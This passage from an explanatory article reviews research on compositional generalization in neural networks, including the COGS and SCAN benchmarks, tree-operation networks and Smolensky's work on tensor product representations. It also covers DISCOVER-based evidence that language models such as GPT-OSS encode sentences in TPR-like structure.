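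COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen introduced in 2020, tests whether a network can translate an English sentence into a logical formula that expresses its meaning. Some of its tests are lexical, such as handling *hedgehog* as an object after seeing it only as a subject. Others are structural. The training data contain phrases like *the cake on the plate* only as objects, but the test includes *The pizza in the oven burned*, where such a phrase is the subject. According to *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026), transformers originally scored 96–99% on sentences like those in training but only 16–35% on the new combinations.

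Some of this failure came from the test itself. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) point out that two of the three structural tests in COGS require variable names that never occur in training, which makes those tests practically impossible for an ordinary transformer. Other researchers have argued that structural tests are unfair in general, because the training data do not determine the right answer. Moisio and colleagues reply that people easily understand sentences with structures they have never seen, and note that Kim and Smolensky made a similar argument in 2024.

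### Networks that operate on trees

Smolensky's group responded to such failures by building in more structure. *Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization* (Soulos, Hu and colleagues, 2023), which Smolensky co-wrote, describes a network that stores trees as TPRs and has three basic tree operations built in: take the left branch, take the right branch, or join two trees. A small transformer learns only which operation to apply to which trees at each step. Early in training it blends several operations, which lets it improve gradually, but by the end it almost always picks one.

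On three of four artificial tasks, such as turning a sentence into its logical form, this network scored 100% even with new words and new structures. The other networks mostly scored 0% on those tests, and never above 19%. When the researchers made the network learn the three operations, its score on new structures fell to 35%. When they forced it to make all-or-nothing choices during training, its accuracy fell below 10% on everything, including the training data. At least for this design, both the symbolic operations and the continuous blending were necessary.

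The network could only turn trees into other trees. Soulos, Conklin and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations*, extended it to ordinary sequences and cut its size from 72 million parameters to 1 million. They tested it on SCAN and on GeoQuery, a set of several hundred questions about geography that a system has to turn into database queries. These are the best results from five runs:

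| Test | Plain transformer | Tree network |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, words absent from training | 0% | 99% |
| SCAN, longer outputs | 7% | 75% |
| SCAN, very different mix of combinations | 2% | 3% |
| GeoQuery, ordinary questions | 88% | 73% |
| GeoQuery, new sentence templates | 79% | 20% |

The tree network handles new words impressively, presumably because it can move a word into position without knowing anything about it. To succeed with longer outputs, it needed a parser that the researchers wrote for SCAN, and it scored 6% without it. It did worse than the plain transformer on GeoQuery, the only one of these tests with natural questions. The researchers suggest that the dataset was too small and varied for the network to find a compositional solution.

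### What more recent models can do

Fu and Liu (*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, 2026) trained two small language models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on several of these tests. The models scored 81–84% on COGS, far above the original transformers, but only 12–23% on longer outputs in SCAN. Rewarding correct final answers worked somewhat better than training the models to imitate the answers word by word.

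COGS scores can overstate how well a model composes, because 18 of the 21 categories are lexical. If the categories were equally large, a model that got every lexical case right and every structural case wrong would score about 86%. Pretrained models also have an advantage on the lexical cases, since they have probably read many sentences with *hedgehog* as an object. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky warned in 2022 that such exposure leads researchers to overestimate compositional generalization.

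A harder successor called SLOG adds 17 structural categories. In *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, Wei (2026) reports that a system with hand-written rules of composition scored 70.8%, and a small network that learned its rules scored 67.3%. The language models T5 and LLaMA scored about 40%, and a plain transformer scored 27%. But the last three scores date from 2023, and Fu and Liu's models were also well behind the leading models of 2026, so neither set of results shows what the best current models can do.

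### Structure or varied data?

Moisio and colleagues doubt that the transformer's design was the main problem. Their transformer scored 1.7% on the COGS test that uses phrases like *the pizza in the oven* as subjects. They then added other kinds of noun phrase to the training data, such as *a big dog* and *a mouse that walked*, but none of the additions put a prepositional phrase in a subject. Accuracy rose to about 73%, whereas adding more sentences of the old kinds made no difference. Adding two invented constructions raised it to 92.4%, though this gain is less surprising because the constructions somewhat resembled prepositional phrases.

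Different training sentences helped so much that the design of transformers does not seem to prevent them from generalizing in this way. Other work also suggests that the data matter a great deal. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found that larger standard networks with more data learn to generalize compositionally, provided that the training data sufficiently cover the range of tasks. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) concluded that compositional generalization in image recognition depends on the variety of concepts and combinations in the data, and that more data of the same kind is not enough.

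A weaker version of the 2022 diagnosis could still be right, with built-in structure as one way to get compositional generalization and varied data as another. Built-in structure might still let a network learn from much less data, as it did in the digit-copying experiment. That would matter for a theory of the human mind, which has to explain how people learn from comparatively little language.

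Developers of the leading models have mostly relied on training rather than building compositionality into the design. In *From Frege to ChatGPT*, Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) observe that the networks behind recent advances were not designed around compositionality, and suggest that training on large amounts of text teaches a network how to learn new combinations. Llama and Qwen, whose designs are public, are transformers without built-in TPRs, and no leading company is known to use TPRs. Many specialized methods reach nearly perfect scores on SCAN and COGS, but *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality ?* (2025) points out that they need either extra training data or drastic design changes that nobody has shown to work at scale beyond these tests.

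Soulos and colleagues hoped in 2023 that their tree network would eventually scale to language modelling. Their 2024 version still learned each small task from scratch, and they left large pretrained models out of the comparison because they wanted to test only the designs. So in practice scale has overtaken built-in structure, but apparently nobody has trained a TPR network on as much text as a leading language model to see which would generalize better.

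## What language models changed in his view

In 1990 Smolensky wrote that the learning rules and simulators of the day did not seem powerful enough, "in the short term at least", for networks to learn structured encodings of language. In August 2026 McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, quoted that passage and concluded that networks could now learn such encodings.

His route there was less direct than this suggests. In 2019 McCoy, Smolensky and others introduced DISCOVER, a method that tests whether TPRs can stand in for a trained network's vectors without changing its behaviour. They found TPR structure in small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time. In 2020 Soulos, Smolensky and others applied the method to a network trained on SCAN, and had a second network work out the roles. (This was the network in which they changed *twice* to *thrice*.)

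So when Smolensky and his co-authors called in 2022 for building such structure into networks, he already knew that small networks could learn it. The two positions are compatible, since a network might learn roles for a tiny command language and still fail to learn them for English. But he and his co-authors also wrote in the 2022 paper that traditional networks lacked compositional encodings, which fits awkwardly with the earlier results.

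Smolensky's emphasis had shifted by 2024, when he, Fernandez and colleagues suspected in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* that transformers succeed because they already combine continuity with compositionality. In 2026 McCoy and colleagues went further and argued that standard networks develop tensor product representations (TPRs) through training alone.

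If the joint papers reflect his own view, he has mainly changed his mind about where the structure comes from. The mathematics is unchanged since 1990, and he still thinks a successful network needs explaining and symbols are part of the explanation. He hasn't given up on design either. The 2024 paper sketches a transformer that reserves part of each vector for discrete variables, and the 2026 paper suggests that people, who learn from far less language than these models, might need a built-in disposition towards symbols.

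### A transformer programmed by hand

The 2024 paper is about in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. Smolensky and colleagues wanted to know how a network could do this with meaningless symbols. A model that continues *twice a* with *a a* may be relying on the English meaning of *twice*. In their task, a single example sets the pattern, so if the example pairs *thrice x* with *x x*, the right answer to *thrice a* is *a a*.

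In the main case, the example pairs the question B C V D E with the answer D E V B C. The new question is F G V J K L, and the correct answer is J K L V F G. The network has to infer that V is fixed, that the strings on either side of it swap places, and that the new strings can differ in length from the old ones.

Their program for such tasks was a list of productions, a format used in classical AI and several theories of human thinking. Each production sets certain variables if certain others have particular values. Software then translated the program into the weights of a transformer.

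The translation relies on attention. At each position, a transformer computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at other positions and retrieves the value where they match. In the hand-built network, a match means that a production's condition holds. The network then performs the production's action by using the retrieved value to write new settings into the vector at the query's position.

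Suppose the network has just written J. Earlier productions have labelled every symbol with the string it belongs to, so the vector for J records that it is in the second string. A production finds the symbol that follows J in that string of the question and copies it, which gives K. Repeating this gives L. The string is now finished, so other productions check what follows the second string in the example's answer. V comes next and then the first string, so the network writes V, F and G.

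The labels record structure in a form that later layers can read. According to the 2022 paper, transformers failed to keep such a record. But this is a modified transformer. Its attention selects exactly one position instead of blending several, each variable holds exactly one value, and some layers repeat until nothing changes. It also passes its whole final vector to the next position, whereas a standard model starts the next position from the word it just generated.

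The hand-built network answered 1,000 items correctly in each of four conditions. This mostly confirms that the translation works, since the researchers supplied the algorithm. It is more informative next to three small transformers that had to learn the task from about 280,000 examples:

| Test | Trained transformers | Hand-built network |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of item | 86–100% | 100% |
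| Symbols seen only in simple repetition | under 1% | 100% |
| Strings of seven symbols | 63–71% | 100% |
| Seven strings to rearrange | 18–33% | 100% |

Smolensky and colleagues also tested twelve language models on 100 items each in the autumn of 2024. GPT-4 did best, with 75%. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 18%, which may reflect the format of the test as much as the model's ability. All twelve models are now well out of date.

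They also proved that productions of this kind are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation that a computer can, given enough space and time. Five productions reproduce one instruction of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. In a second construction, the prompt contains the instructions, and five repeating layers can run any program written there. They say that these results concern what the modified design can compute, and not whether a network could learn such a program through training.

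Their larger claim is therefore conditional. If trained language models turn out to use the same mechanisms, they write, this is "a vindication of symbolic theory", and the symbols will have arisen by learning from data, which never happened in purely symbolic systems. They allow that linguists and the builders of classical AI might instead have been wrong to rely on symbols.

They also return to understanding. The models' failures with new combinations suggest to them that, if these systems "understand" the world at all (the quotation marks are theirs), they do so in a way basically unlike ours. This is milder than the 2022 statement that traditional networks do not understand that the world is compositional, though both claims are based on how systems handle new combinations.

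A 2023 study by Feng and Steinhardt, which Smolensky and colleagues cite, had already provided a hint that trained models use something like the labels. After a language model read that K lives in WA and J lives in MD, it had in effect added one marker to the vectors for K and WA and another to those for J and MD.

### How DISCOVER works

The 2026 paper looks for TPRs in networks that nobody programmed. DISCOVER has four steps:

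1. Take a trained network, such as one that reverses lists of letters.
2. Make a guess about the fillers and roles. The fillers might be the letters, and the roles might be positions counted from the left, from the right, or from both ends.
3. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors and a linear transformation of the whole sum until the TPRs are as close as possible to the network's own vectors.
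4. Put the TPRs in place of those vectors and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

The fit can easily fail. In ten networks that reversed lists, accuracy stayed at 99.98% or higher with roles counted from both ends, but it was poor with roles counted only from the left. Roles defined by neighbouring letters also did worse, even though there were 729 of them compared with 21, so success doesn't depend only on having more numbers to adjust. When networks learned to alphabetize lists, a task in which the original order is irrelevant, even a scheme that ignored order worked reasonably well.

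The average accuracy with both-ends roles never fell below 97.3% across four network designs and three tasks. Two of the designs were traditional feedforward and recurrent networks. The reason given in 2022 for saying such networks lack understanding no longer holds, at least on these small tasks.

### From lists to language models

McCoy and colleagues then examined seven language models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. They guessed that a model's vector for a full stop summarizes the sentence before it. To check, they trained a separate network, a decoder, to reconstruct the sentence from that one vector. The decoder reconstructed simple sentences such as *The spy helped the poet* perfectly, and usually reconstructed more than half of the complex ones word for word. It did about as well or better when given TPRs with suitable roles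 instead of the models' vectors.

Because a separate decoder did the reading, this could not show that the models themselves use the structure. So the researchers replaced GPT-OSS-20b's own vectors, in every layer and for all the input that varied between items, and let the model continue from there. The six tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting what short Python programs return, and three ways of rewriting English sentences: into the passive, into the present tense, and into questions.

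Under the best role scheme, each word's vector encodes that word and all the earlier ones, with roles suited to the task, such as subject noun or second digit. With these TPRs, the model was almost as accurate as with its own vectors. The largest average drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

They also edited single parts. For the sentence *The economists stopped the polite tourists*, they subtracted the vector for *polite* as the object's adjective and added the one for *polite* as the subject's adjective. GPT-OSS then usually behaved as if it had read *The polite economists stopped the tourists*. When they edited the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, the answer changed from −14 to −34. Over 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 0.903.

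The researchers tested whether such edits only change a word's place in the sentence. They compared pairs of edits that both moved an adjective from, say, fifth place to eighth, but between different grammatical positions. If only word order mattered, either edit would work in either sentence. With prepositional phrases, the edit for the wrong grammatical positions succeeded at most 7% of the time, while the right one succeeded at least 94% of the time. The difference was less clear with relative clauses, where a wrong edit worked in up to 61% of cases.

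### Familiar words in unfamiliar roles

A good fit can still be misleading, because a network might use unrelated vectors for "cats" as subject and "cats" as object, and DISCOVER could imitate it by memorizing every word-role pair.

McCoy and colleagues therefore withheld some pairs while fitting DISCOVER. For instance, they fitted it only on lists without C in third position, then tested it on lists with C there. If the network stored unrelated vectors for each pair, DISCOVER could do no better than chance at placing the letters from withheld pairs. Three such letters can be arranged in six ways, so it would be right one time in six.

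DISCOVER clearly beat guessing for nearly all the networks, including all seven language models. For GPT-OSS, it beat guessing on five of the six tasks. The exception was arithmetic, where accuracy in a preliminary check with two unfamiliar pairs was 43%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The paper doesn't explain this result, though arithmetic would be expected to be among the most symbolic of the tasks.

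These successes often depended on a penalty that discourages DISCOVER from using more dimensions than it needs. In three language models the researchers checked, accuracy on unfamiliar pairs was 0% without the penalty and 86–90% with it. This dependence is probably less of a problem than it sounds, because without the penalty DISCOVER has room to memorize each pair separately, so it has little reason to find a shared pattern even if one exists. The researchers also built one network with true TPRs and another with a random vector for every pair. DISCOVER fitted both on familiar pairs, but handled unfamiliar ones only in the network with TPRs.

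### Why an idealized vector might work better

McCoy and colleagues think their results support limitivism, Smolensky's view that networks are only approximately symbolic. One reason is that the edits worked often but not always, whereas a true symbol system would respond correctly every time. An implementationalist could reply that the edits use estimated vectors, so some failures may come from DISCOVER rather than the model.

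Their more interesting reason comes from the complex sentences. From the full-stop vectors in GPT-OSS's middle layer, the decoder reconstructed 71% of the sentences exactly. Given TPRs instead, it reconstructed 96%, although it was trained only on the model's own vectors. The researchers infer that those vectors follow the TPR pattern imperfectly, and that the decoder learned to rely on the pattern and so does better when the pattern is exact.

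Some of the rise from 71% to 96% could come from restored information rather than tidier structure, because DISCOVER builds each TPR from the actual words of the sentence and so puts back any word the model's vector has lost. Alternatively, and consistent with implementationalism, the vectors might contain exact symbols alongside other material, such as expectations about the next sentence, that interferes with decoding. This is somewhat less plausible if the two are cleanly separate, because a decoder trained on 200,000 sentences should have learned to ignore the other material.

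Not every idealization helped. Tensor product representations (TPRs) with syntactic roles, or with no order at all, did much worse than those with positions counted from both ends, so the decoder was relying on some particular structure. This is a reply to an eliminativist who might object that a fitted curve is always smoother than the data, and that this doesn't show the data have an underlying curve.

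The result fits limitivism quite well, but it is weaker evidence that networks approach symbol systems *in the limit*. The paper doesn't commit to a particular limit, but mentions more training, larger networks, finer numerical precision and less noise as candidates. A more direct test would be to vary one of these and see whether the gap between 71% and 96% closes.

### Limits, and an independent test

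The experimenters chose the role schemes. A scheme more detailed than the one a network uses will still fit well, so a good fit does not identify the network's actual roles. Several rival formulas for binding are also special cases of the transformed TPRs that DISCOVER fits, so DISCOVER cannot distinguish between them.

The tasks are all fully systematic, meaning a short conventional program could do them perfectly, but most uses of language are not. Word order also fitted the full-stop vectors better than syntax did, even when the researchers trained new decoders to produce a sentence's grammatical tree. Syntactic roles did slightly better than word order in GPT-OSS's sentence tasks, however.

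DISCOVER also doesn't explain how a network produces its vectors. The paper compares this to a biologist describing a finished feather but not how it grows. This matters for the "vindication" of 2024, which depended on finding the *mechanisms* in trained models. The 2026 results concern the encodings, and nobody has yet shown that GPT-OSS applies anything like productions to them.

Some support comes from outside Smolensky's group. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (May 2026), Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg studied a small transformer that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from 20 million lists of moves. Earlier researchers had found that the transformer's vectors encode the board, and had read the board state from them using 192 separate directions, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64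 squares. This is like having unrelated vectors for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object.

Lee and colleagues instead trained a probe with one vector per square (the roles) and one per state (the fillers). It decoded the board with the same 99% accuracy, using little more than half as many parameters, and the 192 directions could be recovered from it almost perfectly when its role vectors were large enough. Replacing one square's filler changed the predicted moves as the rules require. Edits with the separate directions worked about as well, so the case for TPRs here depends on the shared structure. An Othello board also divides unusually neatly into roles and fillers, and the network studied was not a language model.

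### Compositional encodings without compositional generalization

Neural networks have often failed on new combinations, such as *hedgehog* as an object when it had appeared only as a subject in training. This is puzzling if networks encode sentences compositionally. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop compositional encodings only for combinations in its training data.

They illustrate this with word2vec, a system from 2013 that learns one vector for each word. Its vectors are known for a kind of arithmetic in which *king* minus *man* plus *woman* comes close to *queen*. They assume for the sake of argument that this works, though later researchers questioned how well it does. Word2vec is a lookup table, and nothing in its design makes related words have related vectors, so the pattern comes entirely from training. If the training text had never contained *queen*, training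 could not have made its vector fit the pattern, however regular the other vectors were.

This also explains why the test with unfamiliar pairs doesn't contradict the failures. The researchers withheld those pairs from DISCOVER, but not from the language models, whose training data probably included most of them.

A transformer, however, computes its vector for *hedgehog* as an object from its general vector for *hedgehog* and the surrounding words, rather than looking it up. It therefore has at least a possible way to represent combinations that were not in its training data. The thought experiment is meant to show only that the situation is possible, and whether transformers are in it is a question for future work. If they are, there would still be a reason to build binding into a network, since a built-in operation produces a vector for every combination, whether or not it occurred in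 training. Later layers would still have to learn how to use that vector.
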